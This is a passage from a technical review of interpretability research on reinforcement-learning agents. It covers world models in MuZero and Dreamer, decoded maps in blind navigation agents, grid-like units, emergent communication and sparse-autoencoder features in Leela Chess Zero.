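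The researchers trained the decoder jointly with the rest of the network, which may have put information into the latent states that ordinary MuZero would leave out. For the Atari games, they also added a loss that pulls encoded and predicted states together. These agents played about as well as ordinary ones overall, but their latent states may still differ.

A blurred or missing object is also hard to interpret. In Breakout, the decoder often failed to draw the ball even with no imagined steps, yet the agent averaged 359 points. It could hardly have scored that many without tracking the ball somehow. The ball covers few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error.

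### How the search copes with errors

Tree search averages the values of many positions, so their errors can cancel out. For example, errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2 along one line average to zero. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that averages over 15 or 30 imagined steps were much more accurate than single values. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range. An error that is the same for every move does no harm, because it doesn't change how the moves rank.

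The search sometimes continues past the end of the game because nothing in the model stops it. In Gomoku, the boards decoded for these positions were blurry, but the values still matched the game's result for about ten steps after it ended.

Larger searches continued to help in Go and Gomoku, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen a similar difference between Go and Atari. In Go, MuZero's learned model did as well as AlphaZero's perfect one even with 10 seconds of search per move, a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations.

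Guei and colleagues argue that search still works if the average error tends to zero. However, they measured the errors along games that MuZero played. A search favours moves with high estimated values, including overestimated ones, so the errors in its tree may cancel less completely. This could be why very large searches harm performance.

### Dreamer's decoded imagination

Dreamer, another family of model-based agents, trains its latent states to reconstruct what the agent sees. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) sets out the equations for DreamerV3. In slightly different notation, they are:

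- Memory: mₜ = F(mₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- State when the agent can see the image xₜ: zₜ ~ q(z | mₜ, xₜ)
- State when it is imagining: ẑₜ ~ p(z | mₜ)

Dreamer's latent state is the pair (mₜ, zₜ), where zₜ is sampled randomly. The network uses this pair to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image. Another loss term keeps the distributions q and p close, which links encoded states to imagined ones. MuZero lacks this link. Dreamer's policy and critic train entirely on imagined sequences.

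Researchers can therefore watch what the model predicts. In *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022), DreamerV2 received 15 real frames and predicted the next 35. Over those 35 frames, the objects lost their shape and changed colour.

Like a probe, a decoded frame shows what information the latent state contains, but not whether the policy uses it. The decoder may reconstruct the background accurately even if the background has no effect on the agent's actions. In a game with a ball and paddle, an experimenter could test whether the policy uses the ball's position by changing the latent state until the decoded ball moves, then checking whether the paddle follows.

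Inspecting a world model through its decoder may become less common. *CausalDreamer* (2026) notes that predicting pixels takes up capacity with details that a planner doesn't use. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes two Dreamer variants that match or predict encoded observations instead, so they have no built-in decoder to inspect.

### Strong agents with weak models

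A successful agent can have a poor model of its environment. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five model-based agents, froze their models, and let a separately trained policy play inside them. The ball vanished in DreamerV3's model and reversed direction for no reason in another. These faults became visible only when a different policy chose the actions, because the sequences looked consistent under the agents' own policies. This fits what He and colleagues found for MuZero.

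The researchers then trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested the policy in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each row comes from a single training run, but the pattern holds more widely. The new policies did worse in 22 to 26 of the 26 Atari games for each of the four agents tested.

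One explanation is that ordinary training keeps correcting the model, because a policy that exploits an error fails in the real game and the model learns from that failure. Freezing the models partway through training made DreamerV3 and DIAMOND worse but not Simulus, so this explains only part of the gap. Another cause seems to be that the models neglect small objects. Giving extra weight to the ball's pixels during training improved the new policies in four of the five models, though all of them still lost on average.

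In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) set a stricter standard than value equivalence. They call a model faithful if its latent state preserves the whole true state, and if encoding a state and then predicting the next one gives the same result as letting the environment advance and then encoding. They measure the second condition by how much of the variation in the encoded states the predicted states explain after a given number of steps. This measure isn't enough on its own, because latent states that hardly vary are easy to predict.

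One study tested DreamerV3 and two other agents, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple control tasks. On the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, TD-MPC2 scored 29.6% after ten steps when it learned from images. Probes could read positions well but velocities less well, so the researchers supplied the true velocities. This raised the score to 80.8% but hardly changed the reward. LeWM, by contrast, scored 96.7% after ten steps but failed the task, which requires planning much further ahead.

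A policy can evidently succeed without an accurate model of the environment. But the tests used random actions to cover many states, and a model may be more accurate in the states its own agent visits. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also suggest that the policy and value networks may contain predictive information that compensates for the model's errors. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) studies how to recover a model of the environment from value estimates.

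In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) propose an interpretable model that learns from observations and actions without rewards. It reproduces the true dynamics over long horizons with at most a tenth as many parameters as the three models above.

### The theorem that general agents contain world models

The Sokoban agent shows that a network can acquire some knowledge of transitions without a separate model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that agents with sufficiently general abilities must have such knowledge. They assume the following:

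- The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness.
- The agent takes a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

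Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem says that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 when n is 10 and 0.07 when n is 100. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01 and n is 100, the error bound is 0.015, which is larger than P.

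The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose an action opens a door with probability 0.7. The agent's goal is to try the action ten times and get either at most r successes or more than r, and its first move shows which it has chosen. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and of at most seven, 62%. An optimal agent therefore switches from the second bet to the first when r goes from six to seven, which reveals that the probability is around 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late.

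The result holds only for agents that pursue long-term goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent's choices can be optimal for goals that concern only the next step and still reveal nothing about the probabilities.

### What "contain" means

The theorem shows that anyone who can query the policy with enough goals can calculate the transition probabilities. It doesn't show that the network represents them in a particular place or uses them to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. A table listing the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem's conditions, although it predicts nothing. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (2025), could suggest a stronger claim about how such agents work.

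The theorem doesn't cover most of the networks that interpretability researchers have studied. AlphaZero and the maze agents, for example, have one fixed task and don't take goals as input.

The theorem's assumption about performance is also demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent is not optimal and considers only the current state and goal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, on which it does not meet this assumption. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which fixes the maximum goal length n and whose proof needs only n particular goals. But it suggests testing one transition at a time. Their method uses goals that depend on a single transition and guarantees accuracy for that transition alone. The algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it can certify an agent's knowledge of a known environment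 but can't be used to learn about an unknown one.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues' agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see the full state, provided δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, so its choice would reveal nothing.

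The extension also shows that the agent may need to understand little about its environment. Even if all states look the same, an agent can do as well as possible on these goals by choosing the better bet and then moving at random, because it has unlimited time to reach each state. It needs to know the odds for the first choice, but not where it is or how to get anywhere. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow agents were penalized, or if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe.

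## Memory, maps and representations of other agents

An agent that sees only part of its environment may need to remember the rest. In a recurrent network, the activations carried from one step to the next could encode the position of a wall the agent hit earlier, or a prediction of what another player will do.

### Navigation without sight

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents without vision to navigate digital copies of real houses. The agent receives the coordinates of a goal and its own position and heading, all relative to its starting point. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop. It has no sensor for walls, not even touch. It is rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for stopping within 20 cm of it. Its memory is a list of 3,072 numbers and, unlike the Sokoban agent's, has no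 built-in layout that matches the environment.

In 18 houses that were not part of its training, the agent reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. The researchers measured the efficiency of its routes by

SPL = average of S · d / max(d, l)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, d is the length of the shortest route and l is the length of the route taken. If the shortest route is 10 m and the agent walks 16 m, the episode scores 62.5%. The blind agent averaged 62.9%, and an agent with a depth camera scored 83.0%. A hand-written algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored only 46%, even with an oracle telling it which way to turn at each wall.

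The agent's success depends on a long memory. The researchers rebuilt its memory from only its last k observations. With one observation, the agent almost always failed, and its performance improved until k reached about 1,000 steps, in which it covers 89 m on average. Cutting off the memory puts the network in an unusual state, so they also trained agents with a limited memory from the start. Even with a limit of 256 steps, the longest that was practical to train, these agents did not match the original.

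### Units that register collisions

The agent can detect a wall only when a forward move changes its position by less than it should. If the agent is 3.00 m from its starting point, steps directly away and then reads 3.04 m instead of 3.25 m, it has probably hit something. A linear probe on the agent's memory detected collisions with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 units still reached 96%. The activations of these ten units fall into four clusters: one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward moves and two for turns.

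The result shows that a probe can detect collisions from only ten units. But two successive positions and the last action contain almost the same information, and Wijmans and colleagues compared the probe with guessing rather than with an untrained network. They also did not silence the ten units, so we don't know whether the agent relies on them to follow walls.

### A second agent inherits the memory

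To find out what else the memory holds, the researchers let one agent walk from a start to a target, then copied its final memory into a second blind agent at the same start. They had trained the second agent to make the same journey with an inherited memory, without changing the first agent. The second agent scored an SPL of 85.0%.

Comparing this with the first agent's 62.9% exaggerates the memory's contribution, because the test left out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent failed. That exclusion would by itself raise the first agent's average to about 66%. A better comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory or one produced by an untrained network. These scored about 13 points lower than the agent with the trained memory.

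Much of the gain comes from skipping detours. Of 216 hand-labelled episodes, 62% contained at least one detour that looped back on itself, and these detours averaged 101 steps. The second agent skipped many of these loops and also crossed some places the first agent had never visited. In episodes where the first agent's route was less efficient than average, the second agent was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point of that route. That is little more than one step, so the evidence for shortcuts through unexplored space is weaker than the evidence for skipping detours.

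The inherited memory helped just as much on the way back from T to S, which is evidence that it is not simply a list of moves. It also holds less information about detours than about other places, since a network trained to recover the agent's past positions from the memory made larger errors for positions on detours.

### What the decoded maps do not prove

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering the area within 2.5 m of its route. They scored each plan by intersection over union, which is the area of open floor shared by the drawing and the real house, divided by the area that is open floor in either. If the drawing and the house each have 40 squares of open floor and 20 overlap, the score is 20/60, or 33%. Plans drawn from the trained agent's memory averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for those drawn from an untrained network's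 memory.

Part of each plan comes from what the decoder learned about houses. When the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The untrained control shows that training adds spatial information to the memory, but it doesn't show which details of a particular plan come from the memory.

The result did not clearly extend to agents that can see. For an agent with a depth camera, the untrained network's memory gave slightly better maps than the trained network's by the same measure (42.9% against 40.1%). But the trained network's maps were better by a measure that weights floor and obstacles equally (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that detailed maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution.

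A decodable map is also not evidence that the agent uses a map. The second agent learned to read the inherited memory, so it may use information that the first agent stored but ignored. Shortening the memory showed that the first agent needs old information, but not that it needs this information as a map. A direct test would be to alter the memory so that the decoded map shows a doorway in a solid wall, then see whether the agent tries to walk through it. The study includes no such test and no claim about how the network stores spatial information. The same gap exists for the maps that Arghal and colleagues decoded from a language model.

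### Grid-like units in a network that tracks its position

The blind agent's sensor supplied its position, but animals often have to work out theirs by adding up their movements, which is called path integration. Neuroscientists link this ability to grid cells, neurons that each fire when the animal is at any of many places arranged in a hexagonal lattice.

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a recurrent network to do path integration in a square arena 2.2 m wide. The network received its speed and rate of turning, and was trained to output the correct activity of simulated place cells (each active around one location) and head-direction cells at each step. After 15 seconds of movement, its average error was 16 cm, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

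In the layer just before the output, 129 of the 512 units (25%) had activity maps with significant hexagonal symmetry. Across 100 retrained networks, the average was 23%. These units did not appear without regularisation such as dropout, which set a random half of the layer's units to zero at every step.

Banino and colleagues then connected this layer to an agent that learned by reward to find a hidden goal. The agent also received a copy of the layer's activations from its last visit to the goal, and comparing these with the current activations could give the direction to the goal. For example, in one dimension, one group of units might repeat its activity every 3 m and another every 5 m. A position of 7 m leaves remainders of 1 and 2, and a goal at 11 m leaves remainders of 2 and 1. The difference is 1 in the first group and −1 in the second, which is the same as 4 because that group repeats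 every 5 m. The only distance between 0 and 15 m that fits both differences is 4 m ahead.

When the researchers replaced the stored goal activations with those for another location, the agent went straight there and circled the spot. Any usable code for position could produce this result. Silencing the most grid-like units in the goal code harmed navigation more than silencing units without a grid pattern, which is more specific evidence. Even inside the agent, the network containing the grid-like units learned from place-cell targets, so reward did not produce them.

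### Do the grids come from the task or the target?

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, argue that such results depend on hand-picked training targets. They trained more than 11,000 networks to do path integration. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 cm, but few had even one unit that passed a lenient test for a grid pattern. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop grids, nor did those trained on place cells with a simple bump of activity.

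Grids appeared with a special "centre-surround" target, in which each simulated place cell is active near its location and inhibited in a ring around it. The reason lies in the target's spatial frequencies. In one dimension, the strength of frequency k is

F(k) = A exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − B exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the widths of the centre and the surround, and A and B set their strengths. If A and B are both 1, σ₁ is 1 and σ₂ is 2, then F is 0 at k = 0, 0.47 at k = 1 and 0.14 at k = 2. The target therefore favours patterns that repeat at a particular spacing. Without the surround, F is largest at k = 0, which corresponds to no repetition at all.

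The researchers' choice of target also sets the spacing of the grid. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, wider targets produced wider grids, and nearly every network had only one spacing, whereas a rat's brain has several. When the researchers made the simulated place cells more realistic by giving them several active regions of different sizes, the grids disappeared but the networks tracked position just as well.

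Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, defend the link with path integration. They agree that hexagonal grids need centre-surround targets, and add that the units' activations must not be negative. The non-negativity condition favours combinations of three waves whose directions differ by 60°, which add up to a hexagonal lattice. They regard both conditions as biologically plausible and obtained grids with three different architectures. But one of these architectures does no path integration, which suggests that the target can produce a lattice without it. They also found that the units reported by Banino and colleagues were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

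The two sides also disagree about how fragile the grids are. In a reply to the 2022 paper, Sorscher's group argued that grids survive changes in the width of the target. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answer that the reply tested only widths from 11 to 13 cm. They found that small changes in width between 8 and 20 cm could make the grids vanish, even in networks as large as those in the reply. The reply also included code that produced lattices from simple bumps. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, those lattices were square and disappeared with less dropout or a different learning rate, although path integration still worked.

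Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the dispute and do not consider this sensitivity fatal, because the brain could use the right settings. They consider the targets a more serious problem, because real place cells look more like simple bumps than centre-surround shapes. They still think path integration is part of the explanation. If a model only has to encode position efficiently, its lattices are rotated relative to one another. Adding path integration aligns them, as in the brain.

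The review's most useful point for interpretability is that standard recurrent networks can perform path integration without their grid units. In animals, by contrast, disrupting grid cells impairs path integration. In the networks, units that are active in parallel bands seem to do the path integration, and the grids appear to be a by-product of the training target. A unit with a striking activity map may therefore have little to do with how a network solves its task.

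### Teammates and future objectives

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in Quake III Arena, using only the screen image and game points. The agents won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. They learned to follow teammates and defend their base, and their activations encoded high-level facts about the game, including their teammates' situation.

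A probe that decodes "my teammate has the flag" from an agent's activations could be detecting memory or a description of what is on the screen. It tests memory only when the current image doesn't show the answer, and it should also beat a probe applied directly to the last few frames. Following a teammate who stays in view isn't good evidence of memory either.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), Raiman, Zhang and Wolski trained a separate model to predict the system's future objectives from its recurrent memory. They report signs of subgoals minutes before the system carried them out, and interpret these signs as evidence of planning.

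However, an objective can be predictable before the agent has settled on it. Suppose a team usually attacks whichever building is nearest to most of its players. If a predictor that uses only the players' positions is right 70% of the time, one that uses the agent's memory and is right 75% of the time provides little evidence of a plan. The relevant measure is therefore how much more accurate the memory-based predictor is than one given the whole game state. Raiman and colleagues' analysis of the matches against the world champions, OG, is qualitative, so it can't provide that comparison. To show that the objective guides the agent, researchers would also have to change it in the agent's memory and check whether the team goes elsewhere, as Bush and colleagues did with routes in Sokoban.

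### Signalling games

Some agents can send each other messages, and researchers study how the agents learn to do this. In a typical signalling game, a sender sees a target image and transmits one or more symbols. A receiver then has to pick out the target from a set of images. Both get a reward if the receiver is right. The symbols have no meaning at first, so any code the agents share must come from training.

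When a receiver must pick the target from two images, guessing succeeds half the time, so 95% success would show that the sender's messages carry information, but not what information they carry. In *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018), the agents' internal representations of images became almost perfectly aligned with each other but did not capture the conceptual properties of the objects. For example, if the sender transmits "A" when the target is the brighter of two photographs, the receiver can pick out a dog next to a cat without either agent representing dogs or cats.

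Adding more images makes the game harder but does not force the agents to use concepts. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) studies a version in which the receiver chooses among 128 images, and points out that agents could still succeed with a code for low-level image content. In principle, seven yes-or-no facts about pixels can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 images. A better test would give the receiver a different photograph of the same kind of object, with new lighting and background. The agents should then succeed only if their code describes objects rather than pixels.

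### Messages that nobody uses

A message can also be informative without affecting anyone. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained agents on matrix games, in which each player chooses an action and a table gives the rewards. They added a message channel and found that, in one case, an agent's messages revealed its next action but had no effect on the other agent or the environment.

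A common measure of what a message reveals is mutual information,

I(m; a) = Σ p(m,a) log₂ [p(m,a) / (p(m)p(a))]

where m is the message and a is the sender's action. If the sender plays left and right equally often, always sending "A" before left and "B" before right, the mutual information is 1 bit. This may happen simply because the same layers of the network produce both the message and the action. Now suppose the listener plays left with probability 0.6 after either message. The message has no influence on the listener, although its mutual information with the sender's action is the highest possible.

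To measure how much a message influences the listener, an experimenter replaces the message, keeps everything else the same and compares the listener's action probabilities. If the listener plays left with probability 0.9 after "A" and 0.2 after "B", the message changes that probability by 0.7. Observing that the listener acts differently after different messages in ordinary play does not establish influence, because both agents may be responding to the same event. Probes and interventions on activations differ in the same way, but within a single network.

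Lowe and colleagues note that most papers on emergent communication rely on an increase in reward when agents get a message channel. This evidence is useful but coarse. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, describes a case in which large enough networks memorised the environment and solved the task without using the messages. Success in such a game is not evidence about the language. Scrambling the trained agents' messages would reveal the problem, because their success rate would stay the same.

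### Separating one agent's beliefs from another's

Researchers have recently looked for representations of several agents inside one network. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers trained to predict data generated by interacting agents. A belief here is a probability for each possible hidden state, such as whether a player is cautious or aggressive. Suppose an observer thinks the two are equally likely, and a cautious player attacks 20% of the time while an aggressive one attacks 80% of the time. After one attack, the observer's probability that the player is aggressive rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

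The transformers represent the beliefs of the different agents in separate parts of activation space. The researchers could insert a false belief into one of these parts and steer it separately from the others. But these transformers learned to predict sequences from outside the interaction. They did not act or receive rewards, so the result doesn't show that a player trained by reward would represent each teammate separately.

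Research on agents that learn from reward is moving towards larger systems. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) looks for latent concepts in multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines language models that play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances. It combines features found in activations with summaries written by a language model, and cites evidence that summaries can reveal changes of strategy that are hard to detect from activations alone.

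Diplomacy would be a good setting for testing whether an agent uses a representation of another player. An experimenter could change the agent's apparent belief about one ally from "will keep the agreement" to "will break it", leaving the messages and the board unchanged. If the agent uses a representation specific to that ally, it should strengthen its defences against that ally but treat its other allies much as before. If it became more defensive towards everyone, the edit would probably have changed a general sense of threat.

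## Splitting agent activations into sparse features

A probe can find only what a researcher thinks to test for, such as a collision or a teammate carrying the flag. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a long list of features from the activations and represents each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then work out what each feature means.

### Why single neurons mix meanings

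A layer with 1,024 neurons may have to represent far more than 1,024 facts about chess positions. It can do this because few of those facts hold at once. The network gives each fact a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron, and the directions overlap. In this arrangement, called superposition, each feature involves many neurons and shares them with other features. The same happens in robot policies. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that no single activation in these policies has a meaning that a person can name.

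A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into feature activations z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them:

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D z + b_D, loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The Top-K step keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Other versions keep all the positive numbers but penalise their sum, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but three features, with directions (1, 0) for an attacked rook, (0, 1) for an attacked bishop and (0.6, 0.8) for a check. A check of strength 5 gives x = (3, 4), so both neurons are active although only one feature is present. If the encoder uses the same three directions, it computes 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. With K = 1, only the check remains, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which equals x. If a bishop is also under attack with strength 1, x becomes (3,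 5), and the encoder computes 3, 5 and 5.8. Again only the check remains, so the attacked bishop is dropped, and the decoder returns (3.48, 4.64), with a loss of 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36.

A transcoder has the same parts as an autoencoder, but it takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts that layer's output. It therefore approximates what the layer does, while an autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point in the network.

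### Checking features against the rules of the game

In board games, a program can compute many of the features that a good dictionary should contain. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on two transformers that had been trained without reward to predict the next move in written records of chess and Othello.

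The chess evaluation used 768 facts, one for each kind of piece on each square. A feature's precision for a fact is the share of its activations in which the fact holds. Its recall is the share of the fact's occurrences in which the feature is active. Coverage finds the best-matching feature for each fact and averages these features' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Board reconstruction rebuilds the position using only features with a precision of at least 95%.

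| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The features reflect what the model learned, but the probes show that the model also holds information the autoencoders miss. The reconstruction score is higher than the coverage score because several narrow features can together indicate a fact that none of them matches alone. Increasing the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 features improved both scores, although the usual measures of sparsity and activation reconstruction showed no difference.

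### Leela's layers as half a million features

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues applied this approach to all the attention and feed-forward layers of BT4, a version of Leela Chess Zero with 15 layers and 1,024 activations per square. Without search, BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

They trained a transcoder for each feed-forward layer and a low-rank sparse attention module, or Lorsa, for each attention layer. Each module has 16,384 features, for a total of about 490,000 across all modules, and 30 features per module are active on each square. The training data was 800 million tokens, or 12.5 million positions.

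An ordinary attention head can carry many kinds of information at once. Each Lorsa feature has its own attention pattern but carries a single number:

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is the attention from square i to square j, and w · xⱼ is the number read from square j. The feature then adds zᵢ times a fixed direction to square i. Because the sum has one term per square, a researcher can see, for example, that a feature on h7 gets most of its activation from a bishop on d3.

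Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and individual feed-forward neurons 2.05. The players also judged the features more complex than the neurons, so the features' higher consistency does not come from responding to simpler patterns. Lorsa features might have scored higher if the players had seen which squares contributed to them, but Lin and colleagues hid this to keep the comparison blind.

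### Why precision needs recall

Lin and colleagues also wrote rules to check the labels of 21 selected features. The table shows five of them.

| Label | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Opponent's queen threatens mate | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square of the same colour as own king's | 7 | 100% | 8.6% |
| Target square of Leela's top move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
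| Start square of Leela's top move | 14 | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The last feature is active on only 17 of 1,000 start squares, so it probably responds to some narrower kind of move that the label does not describe. Judged by precision alone, it would seem to be how Leela marks the piece it will move. Recall alone would be just as misleading, because a feature that is active everywhere has 100% recall for any label.

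Precision also needs to be compared with chance. Half of all squares are the same colour as the king's square, so a random feature would have about 50% precision on that label. Mate threats are much rarer, so 67% precision on them is well above chance.

Lin and colleagues attribute low recall partly to feature splitting, in which the dictionary divides one concept among many narrow features. They count a feature as active only when its activation exceeds 10% of its maximum, so the scores don't measure weaker activations.

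### Building a pathway by steering

To see how features combine to produce a move, Lin and colleagues build a graph that they call a reasoning pathway:

1. Subtract one active feature's contribution from the residual stream and record how much the move's probability changes. Repeat this for the other active features.
2. Keep the features with the largest effects (200 in the main case study).
3. For each pair of these, subtract the earlier feature's contribution and measure the relative change in the later one. If its activation falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the effect is −25%.
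4. Draw an arrow where the effect exceeds 10%, and group features with related meanings.

The arrows are therefore based on interventions. In the pathway for the knight sacrifice on g6, rook-attack features on h4 feed into g6, which is consistent with the attention-head evidence for look-ahead.

The pathways for Leela's two most likely moves have little in common. Of the features in either move's top 100, 7.05% on average are in both, compared with 0.17% for randomly chosen features. The overlap rises to 13.7% when both moves start from the same square. Lin and colleagues describe the low overlap as parallel reasoning. However, the policy head scores each move from its own start and target squares, so the overlap would probably be low even if Leela matched each move to a stored pattern.

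### A mate in one that Leela underrates

In the main case study, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela assigns this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen exchange. Lin and colleagues changed the network or the board and measured the mating move's probability again.

| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
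| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three Lorsa features from carrying the bishop's control from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Copy the feature for "defended by the opponent's rook" onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |
| Remove the feature that detects this pawn | 90.6% |

The first two interventions make sense in chess terms, because the mate depends on the bishop controlling h7 and on Black's rook not defending that square. The g2 pawn's effect is stranger, since the pawn plays no part in the mate. Lin and colleagues conclude that Leela gives too much weight to the pawn's role in protecting the queen on h3 and sheltering the king, and that this apparent security biases the network towards a cautious move.

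They trace the effect through two later features. Removing the pawn feature weakens a queen-exchange feature by 37% and moves a feature for rook threats from g2 to g7. But these steps account for little of the change. Removing the pawn feature raises the probability of the mating move by 62 percentage points, while steering against the queen-exchange feature at double strength raises it by only 3.6. Copying the rook-threat feature to g7 lowers the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points.

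Steering against the queen-exchange feature made the exchange of queens 2.0 percentage points more likely, the opposite of the expected effect. Removing the pawn feature cut the probability of the exchange from 26.1% to 0.3%. The pawn feature has perfect precision and recall, so removing it is close to deleting the pawn and, with it, the queen's protection. The experiment shows that the pawn matters a great deal, but the idea that its defence is overrated is still a hypothesis. BT4 failed about 80 of the 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles in Lin and colleagues' test, and examining those failures could show whether a protected queen is a common cause.

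### What the reconstruction leaves out

The features account for only part of what the layers compute. In every module, they explain more than 60% of the variance, and the error vector is on average less than 30% as long as the original output. The fit is worst for attention in the middle layers, where the features leave a substantial part of the variation unexplained.

Lin and colleagues steer the original network, so the missing part still influences the moves even though it does not appear in the pathway. Some of it may be noise, but some may represent a rare tactic that was not in the top 30, like the bishop in the two-neuron example. One way to find out how much the missing part matters is to run the network on the reconstructed outputs. Karvonen and colleagues do this for one layer at a time and measure how much the move predictions get worse. For Leela, the natural measure would be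 playing strength.

### Maia-3 and contrastive autoencoders

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on an early checkpoint of Maia-3, the network that imitates human players. The transcoder's features can help reconstruct the output of a later layer as well as that of their own. They covered only two of the eight layers because computing power was limited and these two had looked the most interpretable.

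Monroe and colleagues annotated the first 20 features of each layer instead of picking good examples. Since the order of features is arbitrary, this is close to a random sample. Of the 38 annotations in the captions, six read "not interpretable" and a seventh says "not fully". Others are specific, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, but one describes either a rook in the corner or a possible centre pawn move, so the transcoder did not separate every mixture of concepts. The annotations are based on the positions that activate each feature most. Monroe and colleagues report no precision or recall for them, and no test of whether the features affect the predicted move. They call these results preliminary.

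An earlier method tried to isolate features related to plans. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, used a convolutional version of Leela and paired a position from a good line of play with one from a worse line, both starting from the same root. The dictionary has common features c and differentiating features d, and an extra loss term separates them:

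‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

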